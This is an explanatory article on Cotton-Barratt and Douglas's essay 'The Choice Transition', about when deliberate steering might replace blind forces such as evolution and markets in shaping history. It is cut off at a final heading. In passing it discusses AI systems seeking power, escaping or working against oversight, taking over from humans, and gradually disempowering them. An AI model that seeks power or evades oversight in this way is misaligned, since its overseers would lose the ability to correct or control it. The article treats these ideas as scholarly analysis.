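# The Choice Transition: Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas on deliberate steering of the long-run future

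## The essay and the forces it says have shaped history

The Choice Transition is a hypothetical turning point in history, after which far-sighted actors would decide which large forces shape the world. The term comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas's essay *The Choice Transition* (2024), which covers the very long-run past and future. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that forces nobody chose, such as biological evolution and market competition, have so far had the most influence on the direction of history. Humans plan ahead well only at small and medium scales. They can put up buildings and run mass vaccination campaigns, but they seldom try to settle what international politics should look like in fifty years. Anyone who became good at steering on the largest scale could keep out any new force they did not endorse, and their position would probably never be reversed. Cotton-Barratt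 and Douglas think AI may bring about this transition sooner than people would otherwise expect, and that the transition could go very well or very badly.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas published the essay on 18 November 2024 on Cotton-Barratt's Substack, *Strange Cities*, and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where Douglas posts as "Raymond D". Cotton-Barratt is a research consultant with a doctorate in mathematics who used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought's page on him. Douglas is a senior researcher at ACS Research and studies how powerful AI systems affect society, according to MATS's page on him.

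The ideas go back to a 2022 residency on AI futures. The essay is dedicated to the memory of Sebastian Lodemann, one of the residency's organisers. Cotton-Barratt shared slides in the summer of 2023, and Douglas joined the writing later. Rose Hadshar and others commented on the drafts. The essay describes the transition and mostly leaves aside what anyone should do about it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas explain in a footnote that value judgements and detailed empirical claims would make a first analysis less clear, but they hope people can help shape the transition for the better.

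### From physics to culture

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas begin with how someone might explain the world at three points in the past. For ten billion years ago, when galaxies were forming and exploding stars were producing heavy metals, the explanation would be about physics. For ten million years ago, when there were plants, mammals and early hominids, it would be about evolution. For ten thousand years ago, when people were taking up agriculture, it might turn to culture and the spread of ideas.

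Each of these forces gave rise to the next. Physical processes produced molecules that copied themselves, which led to living things. These eventually evolved into humans, who could pass on ideas as well as genes. Cultural evolution then became the main explanation for change, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest this was in large part because it was faster. A useful practice can spread within a lifetime instead of the many generations a useful gene needs.

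Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call all three forces blind, meaning that none of them foresaw or intended its results. Astrophysics, chemistry and geology are the most blind, with no intention and no meaningful ability to adapt. Biological evolution can look purposeful, since it consistently favours reproductive success and often produces sophisticated designs. But it works by small steps, each of which has to be useful immediately. It cannot plan ahead, and some of its results are fragile or inefficient.

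Culture is the harder case, because people do have foresight. A farmer sows in spring with the harvest in mind. But on a larger scale, early people had no idea how big the world was, let alone where their habits would lead, and they often did not understand the habits themselves. The essay gives the example of cheese, which people made long before anyone knew about bacteria or fermentation. Somebody handled milk in a way that happened to work, others copied the method, and the versions that worked best survived. In the same way, people farmed well without knowing soil chemistry and kept taboos whose protective effects they did not know about.

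The historian David Christian gives culture a similar place but emphasizes the accumulation of knowledge. In *What is Big History?*, he argues that "collective learning" drives human history just as natural selection drives the history of living things. By collective learning he means the capacity to share knowledge so precisely that later generations know more than earlier ones. Modern science is one of its products, so the process that spread cheese-making before anyone had a theory of fermentation later supplied the theory. If Christian is right, culture has been growing less blind for some time, which makes it unusual among the forces in the series.

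### Measuring a force by its share of the explanation

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas rank forces by their place in the best explanation of a period. In this sense, evolution could "take over" from physics even though physical laws still applied. A complete physical description would in principle predict everything the dinosaurs did, but a good explanation of them is mostly about evolution and very little about particles, so evolution counts as the main force of that period.

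In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas narrow the question to explanations in the style of big history, a field that joins cosmology, geology, biology and human history in one account starting at the big bang. They are most interested in the patterns that drive the growth of further complexity. They then draw each force's share of the explanation as a line on a graph. A second graph covers recent history and adds lines for market forces, science and technology, ideologies and institutions, among other things. They call the first graph simplified and introduce the second with the words "perhaps something like this", and neither is based on data.

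Could anyone replace the sketches with real numbers? Philosophers of history have worked on a closely related problem, the ranking of causes, and their results are discouraging for the graphs. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defines the strength of a cause as a difference:

E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W)

E is the size of the effect, or its probability. C1 is the cause as it actually was, C0 is some alternative to it (often just its absence), and W is the background conditions, which stay the same in both terms. Northcott applies the formula to the Nazi rise to power, using invented figures. In the example, mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together gave a Nazi government a probability of 0.8. The probability would have been 0.1 without the unemployment, 0.2 without the charisma and 0.3 without the anti-Semitism, so the strengths of the three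 causes are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These add up to 1.8, more than twice the probability of 0.8. Northcott sees no error in this, because each cause depended on the others for its effect, so each can be responsible for most of it.

Shares of an explanation have to add up to one, so they cannot be strengths in this sense. The forces in the essay depend on one another even more tightly than Northcott's three causes do, since there would be no human culture without evolution and no evolution without physics. For the beginnings of agriculture, all three would get the highest possible score, and the formula would show no moment at which one replaced another.

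The ranking also depends on the question. Northcott imagines a country in which a richer middle class comes to believe more strongly in political rights, and democratic reform follows. Wealth and ideology may be equally strong causes of the reform. But ideology may rank higher if the question is why reform came soon rather than later, because a change in belief would have acted quickly, while a change in wealth would first have had to change beliefs. A graph with separate lines for markets and ideologies needs a rule for cases like this, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas do not give one.

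How important a force looks also depends on how finely the forces are divided. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas grant that "ideologies" and "institutions" are bundles of many smaller forces, one for each ideology or institution. Each ideology may look minor when listed separately, even if together they may rival the market. Northcott thinks two historians who divide up the causes differently can both be right, because their choice of question and vocabulary depends on their interests, but there is an objective answer once that choice is made.

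Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reject attempts to weigh the causes of a particular event. They point out that rival measures give very different results and that we have no grounds for preferring one. Their point can be illustrated by a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Some philosophers measure a cause by how necessary it was. That measure ranks oxygen above lightning, because no fire could have started without oxygen, whereas a careless smoker might well have started one without the lightning. Others measure how close a cause comes to being sufficient, which ranks lightning higher, since forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. Physics in the essay's story is much like the oxygen. The intuition that it can be left out of the history of the dinosaurs fits a measure of sufficiency but conflicts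 with a measure of necessity.

In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) defend ranking causes. They draw on a large body of psychology to argue that people think about causes in degrees, and that these degrees help scientists pick out causes and decide which information matters most. This is probably enough for Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, who use ranking to decide what an explanation should mention first, though the heights of the lines are still not measurements.

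The preference for big history may be a more serious problem, because it biases the result. In a 2020 *Aeon* essay, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the historian Ian Hesketh complained that big history reduces human affairs to processes beyond human control and favours the natural over the political. If Hesketh is right, anyone who asks for an explanation in this style has already assumed that human decisions play a small part. A political historian of the twentieth century would give them a larger one. Christian accepts that the story depends on who tells it. So the claim that unchosen forces still dominate needs support beyond the graphs, and the best support in "The Choice Transition" is its account of what stops people from choosing.

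### Why human choices do not yet set the direction

Humans today have more control over their surroundings than any earlier generation. They have landed on the moon and eradicated smallpox. Yet a world with nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas remark, does not look much like what people in the 1870s were hoping for on behalf of their great-great-grandchildren. They name three barriers:

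1. Limited understanding. People do not know where the world is heading over the long run, or how their own actions affect it.
2. Low priority. Many people care mainly about near-term results, so the long-term outcome falls out of the interaction of many systems that all aim at something closer.
3. Poor coordination. Even people who share a goal struggle to act together, and conflict, market failure and the capture of regulators by the industries they oversee all get in the way.

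These barriers are matters of degree, since humanity has some foresight, some concern for the distant future and some ability to cooperate. People have used all three to try deliberately to shape the world. The essay's examples include the abolition of slavery, the founding of the United Nations, the rise of communism and the creation of the internet. Some of these projects had significant success, but the number and skill of a project's supporters do not seem to explain very well whether it succeeded. Every project on the list also had important consequences that nobody expected.

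The US constitution is also on the list, and its early history fits the description. The framers of 1787 thought hard about how ambitious people would behave under their rules, and much of their design, including the separation of powers, is still in force. But they did not foresee organised national parties, which their own system encouraged. Each presidential elector cast two votes without saying which was for president and which for vice-president. This procedure failed once parties ran joint tickets. In 1800 Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, tied for the presidency, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. The framers had included a way to correct mistakes by amending the constitution, and the Twelfth Amendment fixed the procedure in 1804.

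Where foresight and cooperation fall short, other forces shape what happens, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas sort them into three rough groups. One consists of arrangements that people once chose and now cannot easily change, such as legal systems, political institutions and corporations. The US Constitution has become hard to change because an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so rules from the eighteenth century still shape politicians' incentives in circumstances their drafters never imagined.

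Another group consists of effects that nobody chose, which emerge when large numbers of people interact. Examples include arms races and the overuse of shared resources, where each party acts sensibly but all end up worse off, and ideas that spread because they are good at spreading. The remaining forces are natural ones, such as people's need to eat, the difficulty of reaching other planets, and a technological landscape that has so far yielded solar panels but no cost-effective fusion reactor. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas admit that the boundaries are not clean. For example, a corporation is a legal form that people designed, but it competes in a market that nobody designed. They add that these forces together narrow people's options and affect which options people regard as viable.

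Factory farming is the essay's example of a market producing something that many people find morally repugnant. The essay gives it only one line, but the mechanism is easy to fill in. Many people want cheap meat. A farm that keeps animals close together indoors can charge less, so its competitors must cut their own costs or lose customers. After some decades most meat comes from such farms, though hardly anyone chose that system. All three barriers are at work: shoppers don't see the farm, the price matters to them today, and one person who gives up meat changes almost nothing.

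Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say only that market outcomes may or may not match what people would actively choose. Factory farming could be a case where they match, since people may dislike factory farms and still like cheap meat more. One way to find out is to ask the same population in a different way. In 2018 Californians voted for Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals that farmers keep in very small enclosures. Shoppers in the state had been buying those products for years, but at the ballot each voter was deciding for everyone at once and didn't have to worry about being the only one to pay more.

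## What counts as a Choice Transition

The alternative to unchosen forces is what Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call deliberate steering. They define it as effort on behalf of large-scale preferences, with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. A Choice Transition is a lasting shift to a world in which deliberate steering governs which major forces emerge and how they balance. Projects such as the founding of the United Nations already involve some deliberate steering, but not enough to guarantee that anyone's choices will settle the long-run outcome. For a Choice Transition to have happened, the steering force has to meet two conditions:

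1. It controls outside forces well enough to keep its position.
2. It has some understanding of the forces that arise within itself, and some control over them.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns came fairly close to meeting both conditions within one country. In the early seventeenth century, these military rulers banned Christianity, severely restricted foreign trade and forbade their subjects to travel abroad, to keep out forces that might threaten them. They also made the regional lords spend every other year in the capital, where the government could watch them and the cost of two households kept them poor. This controlled the lords, but their travel and spending enriched the merchants, and many lords and samurai eventually fell deep into debt to a class that officially ranked below them. The shoguns had not foreseen this force, which grew out of their own system. In 1853 American steam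 warships arrived, an outside force the shoguns could not turn away, and the regime fell fifteen years later.

"Outside" here means outside the steering force. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas set aside interventions from beyond the known world, such as an alien invasion, which could end anyone's control.

Control over internal forces may be the harder condition to meet. A reader of *The Choice Transition* objected in a comment that most earlier forces were forms of Darwinian competition, so whoever is steering would have to control every kind of competition forever, even in their own decision-making. Learning may also work by variation and selection, since people try things and keep what works. If so, a civilization that still wants to get better at anything would leave an opening for habits and groups that spread because they are good at gaining power. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas require only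 "some" understanding and control, and do not say how much is enough.

A Choice Transition would have no exact date. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which was a process. Later historians may say that people now were in the early phases of a Choice Transition, but only if today's weak attempts at steering grow until they dominate.

### What the definition does not require

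Those steering the future need not be all-powerful. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think even a pre-industrial civilization could in principle have gone through the transition, if it had a robust enough ideology to understand and steer its people. Bad harvests and disease could still have ruined such a civilization. In practice they expect the transition to happen in a society somewhat more advanced than ours, though there may be plenty that society cannot do.

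A Choice Transition doesn't require a single chooser either. Many people with different preferences could make most decisions separately if they were good at anticipating problems and could agree to avoid them. They would still disagree, but would waste less in their disputes. At a minimum, they would have to prevent coordination failures that let an important new force push the world where nobody wants it to go. Guive Assadi makes a similar allowance in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper about futures that competition might decide instead. A compromise that fully satisfies no one still counts as chosen if the dominant actors would have been willing to bargain their way to it.

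New forces can also keep appearing, as long as the steerers understand and accept them before they have much influence. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas imagine steerers who reflect seriously on their values and adopt a new theory of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how good it is to bring more people into existence. The theory has a clever answer to the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The theory then becomes one of the forces shaping history.

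This example raises a difficulty about foresight, because the steerers cannot accept an argument before thinking of it, and once they find it convincing, it is already influencing them. They could decide in advance how to treat new arguments, perhaps by waiting a century before acting on one, but they could not choose what the arguments would be.

### Trying the definition on cases

An informed liberal democracy is the clearest case of a transition with many choosers, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say it seems compatible with their concept. Today's democracies would not qualify, because they share the world with rivals and their voters seldom look far ahead. To qualify, a democracy would have to be able to withstand outside forces, and its voters would have to recognize a movement that might end democracy while they could still stop it. Its policies could change at every election, but the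 procedure for choosing them would stay in place whichever values won.

The essay's list of possible steerers includes an immortal dictator, but immortality is not enough. Dictators depend on generals and officials, whose rivalry is one of the internal forces a steerer has to control. A dictator who cares only about staying in power would have to keep anticipating rivals and new weapons forever, and so would steer in that one respect while letting everything else drift. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect a transition only from actors who care significantly about long-term consequences, and it isn't clear whether wanting to rule forever is enough.

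A coalition of AI systems could also qualify, because the steerers need not be human. It would not qualify if each system pursued its own narrow task and the long-run outcome depended on how they competed. Assadi would say humanity had chosen a future steered by AI systems if some group of humans had once decided what goals those systems should have, but a Choice Transition could happen without any such decision.

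An ideology is harder to classify because it has no mind. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas do not count past ideologies as deliberate steering, but they include "an overarching ideology" among the possible steerers of the future. They explain in a footnote that past ideologies may have encoded preferences but lacked foresight. If the people acting for an ideology became far-sighted enough, they could ensure that only its reliable followers ever made crucial decisions, and the ideology would in effect be in charge.

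An ideology in charge would resemble an old, hard-to-amend constitution, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas count as an obstacle to steering. Its followers would be steering only if they still looked ahead. If they apply its doctrine by rote, they are not steering, however firmly they hold power, and they may be unprepared for a problem its founders never imagined.

Finally, a steering power might give up control. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think this unlikely because power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro expects advanced AI systems to seek power for much the same reason. But steerers who placed a high value on not being in control might do it. This case is awkward because a Choice Transition is supposed to be permanent. If the steerers stepped down and blind forces returned, it would seem that no transition had taken place, although nobody could have known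 that at the time. It makes more sense to require only that the steerers be able to keep control, so that those who could have kept it but chose to give it up would still meet the condition.

One of the two authors later conceded, in a review of the essay, that it may be oversimplified in places and that it would be useful to unpack "deliberate steering". The cases suggest starting with the three things steering requires, which are preferences, foresight and power. One agent doesn't always have all three. An ideology supplies the preferences while its followers supply the foresight, and the selfish dictator has foresight and power but hardly any preferences about the world at large.

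### Singletons, Moloch, lock-in and the Long Reflection

The closest existing concept is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas see two differences. A society could go through a Choice Transition without solving all its internal coordination problems, and a singleton might not care about the distant future, which makes it more likely to lose control.

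The two concepts differ less over coordination than they seem to, because Bostrom's is very broad. It includes a democratic world republic, a world in which all advanced cultures share the same basic values, and even a moral code that people enforce on one another. A singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as long as it can solve global coordination problems. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also require much of that ability when there are many choosers, so most worlds that had gone through a Choice Transition would probably be singletons in Bostrom's sense. The concepts differ more over the future. A world government that kept the peace but made only short-term plans would be a singleton without steering the long-run future.

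In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) used the name of a monstrous god for traps in which competition makes everyone sacrifice something they value. He imagines rats that settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their free time composing art. As the island fills up, a sect that gives up art to search for food survives slightly better than the rest, and after some generations no rat composes anything. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say that a Choice Transition roughly corresponds to Moloch's terminal decline. But in Alexander's account, coordination is only one check on these traps. Spare resources are another, which is why the first rats had time for art although none of them was steering. He expects technology to weaken all the checks, so a society that avoids the traps only because it has plenty may not avoid them for long.

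Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use the term "lock-in" for features of the world that are very likely to last for a very long time. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas accept that several kinds of lock-in need no Choice Transition. A good example is another of Alexander's thought experiments, in which everyone in a country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys, complains or fails to enforce the rules. These rules can preserve the system indefinitely, even though every citizen hates it and it matches nobody's values.

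Cotton-Barratt and Douglas make a stronger claim about value lock-in, in which one set of values shapes the future for a very long time and is hard to dislodge. They say it "essentially requires" a Choice Transition. Assadi describes two processes that together could produce it without one:

- **A stable equilibrium.** Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people from the same land, and the industrial revolution later transformed the farming societies. If technology one day stops advancing, there may be no further upheavals of this kind, and whatever practices are most competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.
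- **Selection of values.** Competition can also change what agents want. As a civilization spreads through space without coordination, agents who use resources for anything except making and spreading copies of themselves may gradually lose out. In the end, most agents might care mainly about reproduction.

One set of values would then dominate for ages without anyone having planned it. Riedel proposes a narrower definition, under which values are locked in when an AI singleton holds them and they do not change. This makes the essay's claim nearly true by definition. Under the broader definition, the claim is too strong. Something like a Choice Transition may be necessary to preserve values that competition would erode, such as the rats' love of art, but values that competition rewards can persist without one. Preventing a Choice Transition would therefore not rule out value lock-in.

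The Long Reflection, an idea associated with the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, is a period in which a secure humanity would work out what it values before taking irreversible steps. It is a recommendation, unlike the Choice Transition, which is a neutral description. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think it would be natural to hold a Long Reflection soon after the transition. Holding one earlier would be difficult because humanity could not yet stop a group from settling the galaxy before the reflection was finished.

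They also briefly mention several other ideas. Any Choice Transition would presumably include what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls pivotal acts, which decisively change humanity's prospects. Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a range of futures in which almost everyone gains, and wider awareness of it could make a cooperative transition more likely. Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc", a strategy of favouring defensive technologies, could help bring about a good transition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "yang" to mean projecting one's will onto the world, and a Choice Transition would be an example of this on the largest scale.

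### Lewis's objection

Some people would want to avoid a Choice Transition, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas cite C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943) to explain why. Lewis starts from the phrase "man's conquest of nature". An aeroplane gives its owners power over distance, but they can also refuse to carry other people or drop bombs on them. Lewis concludes that power over nature is really power that some people have over others.

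Lewis then extends the argument to generations. Each one has power over its successors and limits the power of its predecessors by changing what they left behind. If one age learned, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, Lewis argues that everyone born later would be weaker, even with much better machines, because their ancestors had already settled how they would use them. He adds that the last generation would have the least power.

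Lewis calls the people who would do this the Conditioners. He argues that they could not be guided by duty or goodness, since they would be deciding whether anyone should go on believing in such things. They would have only their impulses, which he traces to heredity, digestion and the weather. If Lewis is right, blind forces would still determine what happens, acting through the Conditioners.

A commenter on LessWrong called C. S. Lewis's Conditioners a much older version of the essay's idea. One of the authors replied that Lewis had certainly influenced the essay, but that the Choice Transition is broader and less categorically negative. It doesn't require a ruling minority, and it doesn't assume that anyone can perfectly control future humans, only that someone can steer the dynamics that emerge among them. Lewis contrasted a poultry-keeper raising chickens for purposes they know nothing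 about with grown birds teaching their young to fly, and the author said a Choice Transition could resemble either.

This is a good answer to the worry about impulses, which applies only to people who have abandoned all inherited morality, because steerers could keep theirs and pass it on. The point about a ruling minority is weaker. The commenter was quoting Arend Smilde's summary, *C. S. Lewis: The Abolition of Man*, in which a "ruling minority" becomes a caste of Conditioners. Lewis did expect a few hundred people to rule over billions, but his argument does not depend on it. He wrote in *The Abolition of Man* that all long-term exercises of power must mean the power of earlier generations over later ones, and that would be true even if every living person had a vote. Carlsmith points out that if a democratic, global process settled the values of the future within a few generations, the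 participants would still be a tiny group compared with all the people it affected. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas remark that actors who care about the long term are especially likely to put resources into shaping what future actors want.

Carlsmith disagrees with Lewis that such influence makes later people weaker. He imagines someone who can create either Alice, who would want to make paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy, and who decides to create Bob. The creator knows what Bob will choose, but Bob still makes the choice and is as free as anyone else. Rewiring Alice's brain while she slept would be different, because it would override the wishes she already had. Carlsmith argues that influence on future generations is almost always like creating Bob, since it changes which people will exist, though he grants that this does not remove every worry about tyranny.

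His defence fits the author's reply badly. Steering the dynamics among people would sometimes mean stopping a new movement and overriding the wishes of its living members. A Choice Transition could avoid much of this if what lasted was a procedure that every generation could use and amend. Later generations would then have as much power as earlier ones, including the power to abolish the procedure, so the transition would be permanent only if no generation ever chose to abolish it.

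## Whether the transition is likely and whether it would last

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas guess that a Choice Transition is "very likely" at some point, for some agent or group of agents. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent or coalition with enough power will bring about a transition if it is far-sighted enough to understand and shape new forces, cares significantly about long-term consequences, and can coordinate to carry out its plans.
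2. The world as a whole falls far short on all three criteria, but several trends may push them up.
3. Some agent or coalition will therefore very likely meet the criteria eventually.
4. Whoever steers successfully will probably never lose control.

The first step is close to true by definition. The criteria are the opposites of the three barriers to human choice, so an agent that meets them and has enough power has little left to stop it from steering. But Cotton-Barratt and Douglas do not say how much of the world's power would be enough. Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund for future generations and has effective institutions, so it probably does better than most countries on all three criteria, yet it has little influence over where the world is heading.

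Cotton-Barratt and Douglas name three trends in support of the second step. The first, which they argue for at length, is that technology, and AI in particular, could improve foresight and coordination. They give the other two a line each. The second is that people who care about the distant future are especially likely to spend resources on shaping what later people want, as a church does when it runs schools. But a rival that spent the same money on growth might be richer by the time the pupils grew up, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas do not weigh this against the benefit. The third is that if AI takes many jobs, the middle classes may shrink and power may become more concentrated, so that fewer people would have to agree on a plan.

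The third step is a best guess with no calculation behind it. It could be defended on the grounds that an irreversible transition has to happen only once, so even a small chance per century adds up. To use invented numbers, if each century brought a 1% chance of a transition, the chance of one within 30,000 years would be about 95%. But other outcomes may be just as permanent. If each century also brought a 1% chance of extinction or an inescapable competitive order, the transition would come first only about half the time. Whether a transition is "very likely" therefore depends on how probable the other permanent outcomes are.

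Cotton-Barratt and Douglas allow for two ways a transition might not happen. First, the world may grow more complex faster than foresight and coordination improve. In financial trading, for example, a firm with a better forecasting model soon faces rivals with better models of their own, and the market may be no easier to predict than before. Second, people might avoid a transition on purpose because it alarms them. They would have to stop every group from gaining control, including groups that do not exist yet, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that this itself takes some deliberate steering. People who became good enough at preventing a transition might therefore bring one about.

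### A future that competition decides

Assadi's paper is about a competitive order that nobody chose. In an evolutionary future, competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, judged by what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand if they could have decided deliberately. Such a future need not be bad, and a chosen future can also contain plenty of competition, as long as somebody set up the competition for a purpose.

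Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming, which displaced hunting and gathering even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called this "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

Countries today seem to have more freedom. Many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi thinks nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules would make them more competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last:

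- People can afford uncompetitive habits because they live far above subsistence. If there is a limit to the wealth anyone can get from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must stop growing at some point, and population growth could then push it back down.
- Technology now changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to take over before conditions change again. If progress slows, selection will have time to work.

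If Assadi is right, projects such as the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations are weak evidence that deliberate steering is increasing, because they took place in an unusually forgiving period.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage now but do harm in the long run. States might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That figure is a little high, since a country that started at 15% and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 75%. Even a much richer country might fail to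 conquer a poorer one that had nuclear weapons.

Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing without a world government. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves.

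States find this harder, partly because they cannot bind themselves to an agreement. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could split the disputed resources 60–40 instead of fighting, but the favoured country might then use its gains to demand more. Checking that a rival keeps its word is also difficult. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software that looked honest but cheated on inspections for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it had kept.

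Recent agreements on AI are far from the strong coordination Assadi has in mind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel may help them manage an accident, but strong coordination would require each country to give up advantages over the other.

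In November a group of governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The Dutch government's list has nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and notes that the text is still open to new endorsements. Neither list includes the United States or China. The developers promised to set up ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. But the signatories agreed to little on sharing information about serious incidents beyond supporting existing arrangements and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA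 says the agreement lacks teeth.

The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, would make agreement unnecessary, because a group that can easily defend itself can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Assadi suggests the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible example. For a long time they faced no competition from farmers because no ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which could similarly protect their inhabitants from outside competitors.

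Assadi would count this as a way for humanity to choose its future, but it may not be a Choice Transition. The islanders did not control outside forces, and distance protected them only until ships improved. The inhabitants of an isolated group of galaxies would be safe from outsiders for good, but they would still have to understand and control the forces that arose among themselves, which strong defences would not help them do. Some regions would likely steer their futures while others drifted. It seems most natural to say that each steering region has gone through its own Choice Transition but the world as a whole has not.

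### Putting numbers on it

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, assuming that such a future is inevitable if all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

It is only a lower bound because a world government makes choice possible but does not guarantee it. For instance, the government might not last. Assadi remarks that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time left for life on earth.

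Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. As an illustration, probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give a bound of about 0.34. This figure ignores the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 20%, Assadi's method multiplies the bound by 0.8, lowering it to about 0.27. Together, these two risks leave humanity at most a 53% chance of choosing its future.

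The corresponding figure for a Choice Transition could be higher, because the steerers need not be human and so some AI takeovers would count, or lower, because a defensive advantage may not be enough. Removing the third factor raises the bound, before the adjustment for extinction, from 0.34 to 0.42.

Assadi concludes that only someone with a specific set of very confident beliefs could dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future. This is true of dismissing it completely, but the product of three moderate probabilities can be small. If each condition had a 54% chance of being met after the earlier ones had failed, the lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future would be only about 0.1. Someone with these fairly modest beliefs could consistently think a Choice Transition very likely, but they would need a further argument, because the actual probability of an evolutionary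 future could be much higher than the bound.

### How AI could squeeze out steering

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas themselves describe how AI could help competition win. A company today can make money and still act on the values of its owners and employees, partly because its competitors cannot easily expand to take its customers, and partly because the people who run and staff those competitors have consciences too. If a bank refuses to lend to people who cannot repay, a less scrupulous rival would need years to hire and train enough staff to take its business, and some of the staff might object. A rival run by AI systems could copy those systems almost at once, and they might have no objections. If most markets worked like this, anyone who spent resources on steering towards broader values would fall behind, and it would be much harder to hold on to power while pursuing anything except efficiency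 and growth.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that this would prevent a transition for good. They tend to imagine the highly efficient systems working for people or institutions who could eventually see where things were going and agree to stop it. They make an exception for a world where too many of these systems escape meaningful oversight or start working against it. Even a temporary squeeze could affect who has power when the transition comes.

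This reply assumes that the people in charge will still be able to enforce an agreement. Two months after the essay appeared, Douglas and five co-authors cast doubt on this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so businesses depend on humans as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. If AI systems do all this work better, firms and states that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that do not, and humans can lose their influence without any AI system rebelling.

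People might notice the problem and try to use one institution to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could backfire. For example, if a government taxed the profits from AI to pay an income to everyone who had lost a job, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Some oil states are already in a similar position, because their rulers can live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of the money on lobbying and changing public opinion.

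Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Their argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If mass unemployment led to revolts or a collapse in investment, progress might stall while governments still needed human soldiers.

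"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a transition led by humans look less likely, but it does not contradict the guess that some agent will eventually steer the long-run future. AI systems that had displaced humans might reach the agreement that humans had failed to reach. In that case, gradual disempowerment would delay the Choice Transition and leave humans out of it.

### Whether anyone could steer forever

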